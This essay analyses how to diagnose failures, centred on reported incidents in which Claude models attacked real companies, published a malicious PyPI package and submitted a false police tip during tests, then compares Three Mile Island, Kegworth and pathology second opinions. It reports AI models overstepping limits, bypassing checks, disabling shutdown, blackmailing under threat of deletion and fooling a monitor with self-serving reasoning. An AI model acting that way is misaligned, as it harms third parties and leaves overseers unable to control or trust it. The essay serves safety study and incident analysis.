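Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped its hacking tests the same day, and had found the three incidents by the next day. It published its account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July. In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden "flag". According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation and had no internet access. But the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that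 supplied the test environment.

Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble with its fictional target, found a real company with nearly the same name, and attacked that instead. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application, but stopped after recognising that the company was real.

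Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) It still said that Mythos 5 had gone to lengths that were not ideal, and promised more training on this. It was somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself.

The connection was certainly open, and closing it would have prevented all three break-ins. But that doesn't establish whether the models were merely confused, because closing it would also have stopped a reckless model. Anthropic relied on Claude's written reasoning for the claim that Claude mistook real systems for simulated ones.

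Another incident soon made a faulty test a less complete explanation. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its own tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a connection left open by accident could not explain the incident. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, alongside the operational failure.

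### How to tell confusion from intent

Model forensics is the investigation of why a model took a harmful action. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the research site Alignment Forum, classes the action as a mistake if the model did not realise it was causing harm, and as misalignment if the model knew it was going against the user's intent and went ahead anyway.

Suppose a model deletes the code that monitors it. If it was only trying to make a program faster, a simple filter that holds deletions until a person approves them should be enough. If it was trying to escape monitoring, it will look for a way past the filter, and the developer needs stronger and more expensive protection.

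Investigators read the model's reasoning for possible explanations, then work out what each one predicts. They test these predictions by ablating the transcript, which means changing one part of the situation, rerunning the model many times, and checking whether its behaviour changes. "Motivation" here means a simple factor that helps explain what a model does in many situations, and does not require the model to have human-like wishes.

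The post lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one, models working on maths problems disabled the mechanism that would shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. They stopped once the researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the maths. In another, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs when it faced deletion. Removing the prompt line that told it to consider what the situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals cut the rate to 18%. The researchers chose these cases to show that innocent explanations exist, so the list is weak evidence of how common such explanations are.

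Their worked example uses Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers asked it to add an automatic check to a code library and then save a small file. The library already contained many errors of the kind the check looks for, so the check blocked the save. Kimi could fix all the errors or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check 13% of the time, often after writing that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

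| Explanation | Prediction | Result | Remedy if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi thought it should leave the errors alone | Asked about the task as an outsider, it sometimes advises leaving them | It never did | Clearer instructions |
| Kimi was avoiding tedious work | It bypasses the check less often when there are fewer errors | The rate fell smoothly | Training that rewards finishing long, dull tasks |
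| Kimi knew the developer would object | It hides the bypass by choosing a narrower review of its work | It never did | Monitoring that does not depend on the model's honesty |

(The remedies are an inference, since the post does not prescribe any for Kimi.)

The researchers concluded that Kimi really was lazy and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. A developer who accepted this would change the training, because they would not expect clearer instructions to solve the problem. In the meantime, they could make the check impossible to skip.

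The evidence for laziness is weaker than it looks, because shortening the list of errors makes the job easier as well as less tedious. A model that doubted it could finish the job would also bypass the check less often as the list got shorter. Comparing many easy errors with a few hard ones would help to separate the two explanations. However, the post presents only the simplest of the researchers' experiments and says their paper has far more rigorous evidence.

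The test for misalignment is even weaker. The researchers acknowledge that Kimi may have recognised the set-up as a test or misunderstood the review options. It may also have known that the developer would object and made no effort to hide what it had done.

Model forensics has practical limits too. Investigators need the full message history and a copy of the files as they were at the time, and they may not be able to re-create outside websites the model used. They also need readable reasoning from the model to come up with possible explanations. A capable model that meant harm would probably act where it had a good excuse, so its behaviour would look much like a mistake.

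### What happened when Anthropic replayed the incidents

On 9 September Anthropic published a much longer assessment based on similar methods. In it, the company withdrew part of the July explanation and wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

Anthropic's researchers first tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. They showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the items to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly said so about only 1% during the incident. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers asked the copies directly, while the original model ignored the issue for 27% of the items. But it called the other 72% simulated, so most of the gap remains. Mythos 5 evidently knew enough to read the evidence correctly, but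 it had decided early that it was in a simulation and interpreted later evidence to fit.

The researchers then edited the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan, adding more evidence that the internet was real, and let the model continue from there. If confusion was driving the attack, this should have made attacks less common. The added evidence raised the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model still acted against systems outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, with or without that evidence.

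When the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead. So the model needed to be nearly certain that the host was real before it would stop. Confusion about the host partly explains its behavior, but a more careful model with the same doubts would not have published malicious code.

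Opus 4.7 had a different problem. When asked during replays whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time, but 75% of the time it also said that it had permission to be there. The researchers tested the two beliefs separately.

| Change to the Opus 4.7 transcript | Replays in which it acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
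| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Convincing Opus 4.7 that its target was real would therefore not have helped, but telling it that the target was off limits worked well.

Replays contradicted the reassuring account of the internal research model. When researchers replayed the moment at which it had recognised a real company, the model backed off within the next ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have needed about 120 more actions to have even odds of stopping. If its decisions were correlated, it might have carried on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. In July it had seen only one run, and the model probably backed off in that run by luck.

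Some of the results do suggest that the test was at fault. When the researchers gave the same research model a way to end a broken task without penalty, it gave up in every replay within four turns of losing its target. In a fourth incident, which Anthropic discovered in August, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented it. It tried to abort seven more times during the run, and also broke into a third party's system. A better harness might well have prevented that attack without any change to the model.

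One of the August repairs looks less reliable after these experiments. Anthropic had asked its testing partners to state in every prompt which systems are off limits, and to phrase this as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than a claim ("You do not have internet access"). This is sensible because an instruction still applies when someone has misconfigured the connection. But when the researchers reminded Mythos 5 of its limits, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in only 40% if three turns had passed. The incident ran to more than 1,800 actions. An instruction at the start may carry more weight than a reminder in the middle, but Anthropic's results are some reason to repeat it.

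All of these replays have weaknesses. They start partway through a run, so the model may simply be continuing what it was already doing. In the longer ones, another Claude model made up the responses from the outside world. AI graders classified most of the results, and Anthropic's staff could not check them all. Comparisons between conditions should be less affected than the absolute percentages.

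Two careful investigators could also agree about everything Mythos 5 did and still disagree about whether it was misaligned, because they set different standards for misalignment. Claude did not try to conceal its actions in any of the four incidents. Under the test that the forensics researchers applied to Kimi, this would count as a lack of evidence for misalignment. Anthropic calls the behaviour misaligned anyway, because the models continued despite signs that they could be doing real harm. Anthropic says that its own researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

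### A monitor that accepted the excuse

Anthropic also checked whether one of its AI monitors, which reviews transcripts after a run for sabotage and unusual recklessness, would have flagged the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%.

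This is unusually direct evidence for withholding the first explanation from the checker, at least initially. But with the internal research model, the monitor raised the alarm only because the model had identified the harm in its written reasoning. The model's actions alone looked harmless. A checker could judge the actions first and then read the reasoning, although Anthropic does not report testing that order.

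### Looking for the cause in training

A developer who finds that a model is faulty may still not know how to repair it. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

If training had rewarded biased reasoning, such reasoning should have become more common as training went on. Mild forms of it instead fell from 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on to 2.0% late, which counts against that explanation. A narrower pattern is more suspicious. In some training tasks that involved using websites, the intended solution was missing, and Mythos 5 tried things like guessing passwords or making up data. It justified this by saying, correctly in these tasks, that the website was simulated. Only about 0.025% of episodes showed this behaviour, but it closely resembles what went wrong on PyPI.

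A faulty test and a faulty model may have a common origin, because a model trained on broken tasks can bring habits it learned from them to a broken test. Anthropic was already trying to remove such tasks before the incidents. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems. Anthropic admits that human reviewers, who served as the second check on its automated monitors, sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use for longer.

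To see how much harm such tasks could do, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 of them. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this version attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models did. The experiment shows that enough bad training can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that it explains Mythos 5's behaviour, since Mythos 5 was one of the eight models that did not attack.

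Anthropic has better evidence about a remedy. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other, which had no such training, because employees found it more usable. The released version had shown a slight decline in safety tests, but within the normal variation between training runs. The choice resembles OpenAI's decision to launch its sycophantic update based on user data, though Anthropic had a weaker warning sign.

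The company now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, it continued training a half-trained Mythos 5 with a wider range of them. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, biased reasoning averaged about 2.8 in this version and 4.1 in the released model. This is good evidence that the tasks help, but weaker evidence that their absence caused the PyPI attack, since a fix can work even if it is unrelated to the original cause. The two versions of Mythos 5 also differed in how training penalised unnecessary questions.

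Newer models do better in Anthropic's tests, but those tests can't show how the models would behave on the real internet. In a simulated hacking exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly said that at least part of the situation was fake. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its released models in all its simulations, but its own figures show that Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape a test environment more often, at 70% compared with 59% for Mythos 5.

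### Smaller incidents, and some outside a test

The third disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), came out on 9 October. Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on one of its tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says these actions had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

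Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to what it calls "persistence". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), this means that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task. This diagnosis places the fault in the model, and one case supports it particularly well because no test was involved. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Mythos 5 obtained data from a state agency without paying while helping an Anthropic researcher with ordinary work.

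Other cases look more like mistakes. Someone had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final step of a form, and it submitted the form because it expected another confirmation page. Training a model to give up sooner would not obviously help there.

The best-known case is harder to classify. On 18 July, Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It submitted a tip claiming to remember someone who matched the suspect's description, although the page described no suspect. The police system marked the tip as spam. Haiku's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention forms, so the test had a gap. Anthropic tentatively believes the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

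Anthropic could test that view by replaying the incident and telling the model plainly that the form was live and that detectives would read the answer. If the model then stopped, confusion would be the better explanation. If it sent the tip anyway, the company would have a more serious problem. The police department says Anthropic did not find the tip until 28 September, a delay the department called unacceptable.

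### What each repair assumes

Anthropic's measures from July to October rest on different explanations, and several would help under either one.

| Disclosure | Measure | Explanation it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Stop all hacking tests | None (containment) |
| 30 July | Vet outside suppliers more rigorously | Faulty test |
| 30 July | More training on the behaviour seen in Mythos 5 | Faulty model |
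| 31 August | Block escape attempts and unexpected internet access as they happen | Either |
| 31 August | Confirm that tasks are solvable; state what is off limits | Mostly faulty test |
| 31 August | Pause, repair or remove training tasks that reward cheating | Faulty model |
| 9 September | Add impossible tasks to pre-release tests | Faulty model that earlier tests missed |
| 9 September | Expand training on when to stop | Faulty model |
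| 9 October | Cut internal tests off from live websites; restrict web tools | Either |
| 9 October | Change training to reduce misbehaviour such as persistence | Faulty model |

By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed its hacking tests and most of its training, although it had not finished the alignment assessment. Resuming before then is easier to defend because the new blocking and isolation limit harm whatever caused the incidents.

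The October measures will make the training changes harder to judge. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* quotes the company as saying it has dropped some public tests and moved others to offline versions. A model cannot submit a false tip to a live website it cannot reach, so fewer incidents in tests would be weak evidence that the model had improved. Internal use would be more informative if staff still let Claude use the web there and Anthropic counts the attempts its new tools block.

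### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR, which had already investigated OpenAI's agents, to examine all four break-ins independently. According to Anthropic, METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs.

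The arrangement with METR led to the discovery of the fourth incident before METR's findings were available. In July, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found that set, which contained the incident, in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

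In July, Anthropic said its talks with METR covered permission to run the models as well as read transcripts. In its September summary of the agreement, it does not mention running the models or say who decides what METR may publish. Anthropic chose which moments to replay and how to edit them, and it warns that such results are sensitive to those details. With permission to run the models, METR could choose different moments and write its own edits, which would test the September diagnosis much more severely than rereading the same transcripts. Anthropic has publicly released the Mythos 5 transcript, so other researchers can at least check its interpretation of the most serious case.

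## Three Mile Island and Kegworth: wrong diagnoses in nuclear power and aviation

In March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania cut back the emergency cooling water to a reactor that was losing water, because they thought it had too much. Ten years later, the pilots of a British airliner shut down a healthy engine and flew on with a damaged one, which failed just before landing near the village of Kegworth. In both cases, several trained people could have corrected the diagnosis, and official investigators worked out almost minute by minute why they didn't.

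### The valve that stayed open

At 36 seconds past four in the morning on 28 March, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The steam generators could no longer carry as much heat away from the reactor, so the reactor's own cooling water heated up and expanded. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened to let out some of the water and steam. Control rods then dropped into the core and stopped the nuclear reaction, but the radioactive material in the core kept producing about 6% as much heat as before.

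Up to this point the plant had responded normally. The relief valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open and let water escape for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

A light in the control room was supposed to show whether the valve was open. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the light showed only whether the control system had sent the signal to close. The operators relied on the light and thought the valve was shut.

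Two minutes into the accident, two emergency pumps started automatically, adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators judged how much water the system held by the level in the pressurizer, a tank that normally contains water with steam above it. The level was rising, and they had been trained not to let the tank fill because pressure then becomes hard to control. After about two and a half minutes, the operator Edward Frederick switched off one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

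The level had been rising because the pumps were adding water faster than it escaped and because the water was expanding as it heated up. About a minute after Frederick cut the flow, water in the reactor began to boil. The steam pushed more water into the pressurizer, and the level rose further. This seemed to confirm that the system was too full, so the operators drained water out.

The system lost about 32,000 gallons in the first 100 minutes, including what the operators drained. That is an average of 320 gallons a minute, less than a third of what the emergency pumps had been supplying. If the operators had held the same wrong belief but left the pumps alone, the accident would have been minor.

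Other evidence of a leak kept arriving, but the crew found a harmless explanation for much of it or did not see what it meant.

| Evidence | How the crew took it | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| The pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F | A known small leak, plus leftover heat | Hot water and steam were pouring through the open valve |
| Water collected in the bottom of the reactor building | Water of unknown origin | It had come through the same valve |
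| The main cooling pumps shook violently | The pumps might break | They were pumping steam as well as water |

One written procedure listed a pipe temperature of 200°F as a sign of an open relief valve. But the operators were used to readings of about 198°F, because one of the valves had been leaking slightly for some time, so they discounted a higher reading. They were also dealing with more than 100 alarms. Eight minutes into the accident, somebody discovered that two closed valves were keeping emergency water from the steam generators. An operator corrected this real fault at once, but it had no significant effect on the outcome and distracted the crew from the leak through the open relief valve.

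Frederick made one good decision without a diagnosis. When he learned that the building's sump held more than six feet of water, he did not know where it came from and thought it might be radioactive. He recommended containing it by turning off the pumps that were sending it to another building. The crew still did not work out that the water was coming from the reactor.

### Who had the block valve closed?

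The plant had a backup valve, called a block valve, that could stop the leak even with the relief valve stuck open. The operators closed it at 6:22, but it remains unclear who deserves the credit. In the usual account, a newly arrived supervisor saw what the tired crew had missed and had the valve closed. Frederick testified that a supervisor coming in for the next shift suggested closing it, but also that the crew did so because they could think of nothing else to do. Leland Rogers, who represented the reactor's manufacturer, recalled asking about the block valve during a conference call shortly after six o'clock.

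George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, had arrived earlier, at about 4:45, but had not solved the problem. He had never seen a high pressurizer level combined with low pressure, and he was right to find it strange. However, he had learned the same expectations about the plant as the crew, so he seems to have shared their blind spot even though he arrived later.

Closing the block valve was easy and reversible, and it also tested the diagnosis. If the relief valve had already been shut, closing a second valve on the same path should have made no difference. Instead, the pressure began to rise. Someone could have run this test in the first few minutes, before being sure of the cause.

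Closing the valve did not end the accident, because the water that had escaped had not been replaced. Nobody turned the emergency pumps back up for almost another hour, and then they ran at high flow for only 18 minutes. By 6:48, as much as two-thirds of the core was above the water.

### A second person in the control room

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded by requiring every nuclear plant to have a shift technical advisor on duty by January 1980. *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design* (Doane, 2021), written by the agency's then executive director for operations, describes the job and its later history. The advisor had a degree in science or engineering and special training in how the plant behaves in accidents. The advisor counseled the shift supervisor but could not command the crew and was not responsible for operating the controls.

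Keeping the advisor away from the controls makes sense given what happened in 1979. Frederick and his colleagues were trying to understand the plant while silencing alarms and adjusting pumps. An advisor with no equipment to run can ask whether falling pressure is compatible with a system that is too full.

The evidence that the role works is mostly the regulator's judgement. In 1989, the NRC's commissioners called the advisor "a worthwhile addition to the operating staff" because the position provided an independent assessment of accidents. The agency's staff still supported the position in 1993, and in 2021 every operating power reactor in the United States had an advisor on shift. But the NRC imposed the requirement on every plant at about the same time, so nobody could compare similar plants with and without an advisor. A general improvement in safety could equally be due to better training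 or better control rooms.

The NRC also weakened the advisor's independence. Since 1985 it has allowed one person to serve as both advisor and senior operator, and it preferred that this person be the shift manager. The advisor is supposed to question the shift manager's reading of the plant, which is hard to do when the same person holds both jobs. One advantage is that a licensed operator probably knows the plant better and has more influence with the crew, but the crew doesn't necessarily get a second opinion.

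NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, has argued that its control rooms don't need an advisor at all. The NRC's staff agreed in 2021, for that design only. NuScale's computers continuously monitor the plant's vital safety functions, which is much of what an advisor does at other plants during an emergency. The reactors can also stay safe for at least 72 hours without intervention, so a crew has time to call for help. Tests with operators at simulated controls supported the decision. NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* extends the option with guidance on using other engineering expertise in place of a dedicated advisor. Under the NRC's staffing guidance, a plant that does this still has to describe how its crew will get that expertise.

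### Procedures that don't need a diagnosis

The other reform changed the instructions from event-based to symptom-based procedures. Under an event-based procedure, operators first decide what has gone wrong, then look up the response. If they pick the wrong event, they may carry out the wrong response without error. Symptom-based procedures start from the instrument readings, and as Doane explains, operators do not need to diagnose an event to respond to it.

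Suppose the operators at Three Mile Island had been following a rule that said to keep adding water whenever the reactor's water was close to boiling. They could have gone on believing that the relief valve was shut. The pressure and temperature readings would have told them to leave the emergency pumps running, and the core would probably have stayed covered while they looked for the cause. (This rule is a simplified illustration, not a quotation from a plant's procedures.)

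A procedure of this kind is containment worked out in advance, but it depends heavily on choosing the right symptom. In a sense, the operators in 1979 were already following a symptom. They reduced the water because the level in the pressurizer was high, but a high level did not reliably mean that the reactor was full. The President's Commission also found that the plant's existing procedure for a stuck-open relief valve did not state that the reactor would be losing coolant unless the block valve was closed.

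### Kegworth: 19 seconds to choose an engine

On the evening of 8 January 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737-400 climbing out of London for Belfast with 126 people on board. The pilots felt heavy vibration and smelled burning. The lead British investigator's official account, *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990), reconstructs what they did next from the flight recorders and interviews.

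The commander took over the flying, switched off the autopilot and asked the first officer which engine was causing the trouble. The first officer began to say "left", then said it was the right engine. The commander told him to throttle it back. Nineteen seconds had passed since the vibration started, and the right engine was running normally.

The commander later said he had suspected the right engine because the smoke seemed to be coming from the passenger cabin, which he thought got most of its air from that engine. This reasoning had worked fairly well for other aircraft he had flown, but in the 737-400 some of the cabin's air comes from the left engine, and he had no confirmation of smoke in the cabin until later. Trimble doubts that the commander reasoned this way in the few seconds available, and thinks he more likely accepted the first officer's answer, believing that the first officer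 had seen something definite on the instruments. The first officer could not remember afterwards what he had seen.

The two pilots may have made only one diagnosis between them. The commander could have checked it, but he was busy flying the aircraft, and neither pilot stated any evidence for the other to examine.

Both pilots also overlooked the best clue, the left engine's vibration indicator, which went to its maximum within two seconds and stayed there for about three minutes. Older vibration indicators had been unreliable, and nobody had trained these pilots to use the new ones to find a faulty engine. The pointer was also small and close to a brighter number of the same colour. Another pilot with the same training could easily have missed it too.

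Five months later, two more 737-400s had very similar blade failures, and both crews picked the correct engine. One crew relied on the vibration indicator alone because the other instruments looked the same to them for both engines. The commander said it took him time to be certain. Two incidents are a small sample, and these crews may have been more alert because of Kegworth.

### Why the wrong action seemed to work

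One or two seconds after the first officer closed the right throttle, the shuddering stopped. The commander also noticed less smoke and a weaker smell. Trimble thinks the accident would probably not have happened without this coincidence.

The symptoms probably eased because the pilots had disconnected the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power automatically, just before they closed the right throttle. The damaged left engine was surging, meaning the airflow through it kept breaking down, and a surging engine is very sensitive to small changes in the power demanded of it. Without the autothrottle's adjustments, the left engine probably recovered enough to stop surging. The smoke may have come from fan blades rubbing against the engine's seals, and this rubbing presumably eased at the same time.

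This is false confirmation by apparent improvement, in which things get better after an action but for a different reason. It is particularly convincing when the improvement is immediate. Trimble writes that only an exceptional crew would have questioned the connection. The improvement was also incomplete. The left engine was still vibrating and its fuel flow was erratic, but the pilots did not notice either.

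If the instruments gave no clear answer, throttling back the right engine was a sound first step, because reducing power on each engine in turn could have shown which one was faulty. The pilots stopped after that step. They could have restored power to the right engine to see whether the shuddering came back, then reduced power on the left. With the autothrottle off, the shuddering might not have returned, which would have strongly suggested that the right engine had never caused it.

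Closing the throttle also made the diagnosis harder to check. An idling engine gives different instrument readings from one climbing at high power, so the pilots could no longer compare the two sets of readings to see which was abnormal.

The commander ordered the shutdown 43 seconds after the vibration started, then decided to wait and see. Radio calls delayed it further, and the first officer shut the engine down 2 minutes and 7 seconds after the vibration started. The crew had 84 seconds between the order and the shutdown to check the diagnosis, but the cockpit recording contains no sign that they consulted the engine instruments or discussed other explanations. The checklist did not require a shutdown for vibration or smoke unless engine readings were also abnormal, but almost every engine problem they had practised in the simulator ended with a shutdown.

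### The review that stopped and the flames nobody reported

About seven minutes after the vibration began, the commander started to review what had happened. "Now what indications did we actually get," he asked, and began listing vibration and smoke. Air traffic control then interrupted with a new heading, a lower altitude and a change of radio frequency, and he never returned to the question. (Trimble's analysis places this seven minutes after the shutdown, but the times he gives elsewhere make it a little over five.)

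It was the right question, and Trimble thinks that with more time the commander might have realised he could have shut down the wrong engine. But it came late, after the vibration reading had fallen because the left engine was running at low power for the descent.

People in the cabin had better evidence. Many passengers and the three flight attendants at the back saw fire or sparks coming from the left engine. When the commander announced that he had shut down the right engine, several passengers were puzzled, but none mentioned it to the crew. They probably assumed he knew more than they did or had misspoken. The three attendants later said they had not heard him say which engine he had shut down.

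The commander called the flight service manager forward and asked whether there had been smoke in the cabin, and the manager said there had. But smoke could have come from either engine, so the answer could not help him identify the faulty one. It would have been far better to ask what people had seen and on which side.

At 2.4 nautical miles from the runway, the left engine lost power. The first officer tried to restart the right one, but the aircraft hit the ground 54 seconds later, beside a motorway. Forty-seven people died, and 74 of the 79 survivors had serious injuries.

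### Checking the action or checking the diagnosis

Nuclear plants use two formal kinds of second-person check that might seem to prevent this sort of error. In independent verification, one worker sets a valve or switch, and another separately confirms its position afterwards. In concurrent verification, the second worker stands next to the first and confirms that the component and the step are correct before the first worker acts. Plants tend to use concurrent verification where a slip would do immediate harm.

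Independent and concurrent verification both mainly check actions. For example, workers at Three Mile Island had closed the two steam generator valves for a test two days before the accident, and one likely explanation for why they were still closed is that nobody reopened them. Independent verification after the test could have caught that. But if a second operator had verified Frederick's change to the emergency pumps, he would have found that Frederick had done what he intended. A concurrent check at Kegworth would likewise have confirmed that the first officer had his hand on the right-hand throttle. The word "independent" can mislead, because the second worker observes the valve separately but still accepts the instruction about where it should be.

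The shift technical advisor is the closest of these measures to a check on the diagnosis, at least when a separate person does the job. Reviewing and approving the code for a fix at an AI company is more like verifying the valve, as is having two nurses confirm that a syringe holds the prescribed dose.

### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

AI developers usually have more time to diagnose a failure. The Kegworth pilots decided which engine was at fault in 19 seconds, while Anthropic spent weeks on the faults in Claude Code. Developers can also often restore an earlier version of a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, whereas neither crew could undo the failure. This makes it much easier for a developer to justify waiting for a second person to check the diagnosis.

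But the difference in reversibility is smaller than it looks. The operators could have turned the emergency pumps back up at any point during the two hours before they closed the block valve. Trimble judges that the pilots still had time to restart the right engine about 13 minutes after shutting it down. Neither crew reversed its action, because both thought it was working. An AI developer who believes a fix has worked has no reason to roll it back either. Rollbacks also can't undo some of the harm AI agents cause. For example, withdrawing Mythos 5 would not have undone the break-ins at real companies.

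False confirmation is probably a greater danger for AI developers than it was for the pilots, because complaints about a model vary by chance and fixes can overlap, as Anthropic's did on 4 September 2025. Developers can complete the test that the pilots left unfinished. If it is safe, they can switch the suspected cause back on, for a small share of traffic or in an offline copy, and see whether the fault returns.

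Developers can also adopt symptom-based rules, such as OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts, which applies whatever the cause. Such rules are harder to write for the quality of a chatbot's answers. A reactor has a few vital functions, such as keeping the core covered with water, and engineers know roughly how to measure them. OpenAI's user ratings for GPT-4o improved while the model was becoming more sycophantic, so a rule based on those ratings would have misled developers just as the pressurizer level misled the reactor's operators.

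Even with more time, the person making the diagnosis may still lack evidence that others have. Like the cabin crew at Kegworth, the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' message board in May 2026 had evidence that the leaders of the July response lacked. A developer could ask all the teams that work with the system what they have seen before telling them the suspected cause. It could then give the answers to someone who, like the original technical advisors, takes no part in the repair.

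## Second opinions and double checks in medicine

Hospitals check so many diagnoses and doses that researchers can count what a second person changes, whereas nobody could measure how much the technical advisors in nuclear plants helped. Researchers have learned most from pathologists who reread each other's slides and from nurses who double-check medicines.

### How often a second pathologist disagrees

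A pathologist examines thin slices of tissue under a microscope to decide, for example, whether a lump is cancer. The tissue is preserved on slides, so a second pathologist can examine the same evidence before anyone operates.

Graber, Castro and colleagues (2024), in *Root cause analysis of cases involving diagnosis*, report strong evidence that second opinions improve diagnosis in pathology and radiology, with 2% to 5% of diagnoses changing in an important way. The rate varies much more across individual cancer studies. *Changes in multidisciplinary team decisions* cites earlier reviews of 6,000 and 715 cases, and *Relevance of minor discrepancies at second pathology review in gynaecological cancer* gives a range from several studies. Of two papers on breast cancer, *Inter-institutional pathology consultations for breast cancer* sampled reviews at random from one hospital, while *Impact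 of Second Opinions in Breast Cancer Diagnostics and Treatment* followed patients who had asked for a second opinion or whose doctors had requested one.

| Cases | What the researchers counted | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 from several organ systems | Changed diagnosis | 1.4% |
| 715 | Major change in the pathology | 6% |
| The same 715 | Changed treatment | 2% |
| Gynaecological cancers, several studies | Disagreement that changed treatment | 0.6% to 13.5% |
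| 93 breast cancer reviews | Disagreement with clinical impact | 11% |
| 470 breast cancer patients, not yet treated | Major disagreement | 29.1% |

The rates vary in large part because the researchers counted different things and looked at different cases. In the group of 715, major changes in the pathology were about three times as common as changes in treatment. The 29.1% is high partly because those second opinions covered the proposed treatment as well as the diagnosis. The 11% is based on 10 cases, so the true rate at that hospital could plausibly be between 6% and 19%.

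The College of American Pathologists' *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction* (2026) formally recommends this kind of review. It says the reviewer should be independent and at least as expert as the first pathologist, and should finish before treatment begins. This is very close to how an AI developer might practise second-person verification.

The recommendation is backed by many studies, but the evidence is not especially rigorous. In the guideline's methodology supplement, Dintzis, Raab and colleagues (2026) list 52 studies in support of case review. Forty analysed existing records, and none was a randomised trial. The one meta-analysis scored 2 out of 11 on a standard quality scale. Such studies can count disagreements quite well, but they are much worse at showing whether patients did better because of the review.

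Graber and colleagues also cite an emergency department study in which consulting a colleague about active cases cut diagnostic errors by a third. This is only one study, but consulting on an active case is more like an incident investigation than rereading a slide is, because the doctors are still gathering evidence.

### Who is right when they disagree?

When two pathologists disagree, either at least one is wrong or the case has no clear answer, but the disagreement doesn't show which. In *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction in Surgical Pathology and Cytology* (2015), which answers questions about an earlier guideline, the College warned that "the second diagnosis is not always correct" and that some second opinions later proved wrong. Borderline cases are a particular problem. For example, pathologists often disagree about how to grade a tumour, and they agree more when the grading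 scheme has fewer categories.

In the random sample of breast cancer reviews, cancer specialists judged whether each disagreement would affect the patient's care, not which pathologist had read the slide correctly. To determine who was right, doctors need further tests, a third pathologist, or time to see how the disease develops.

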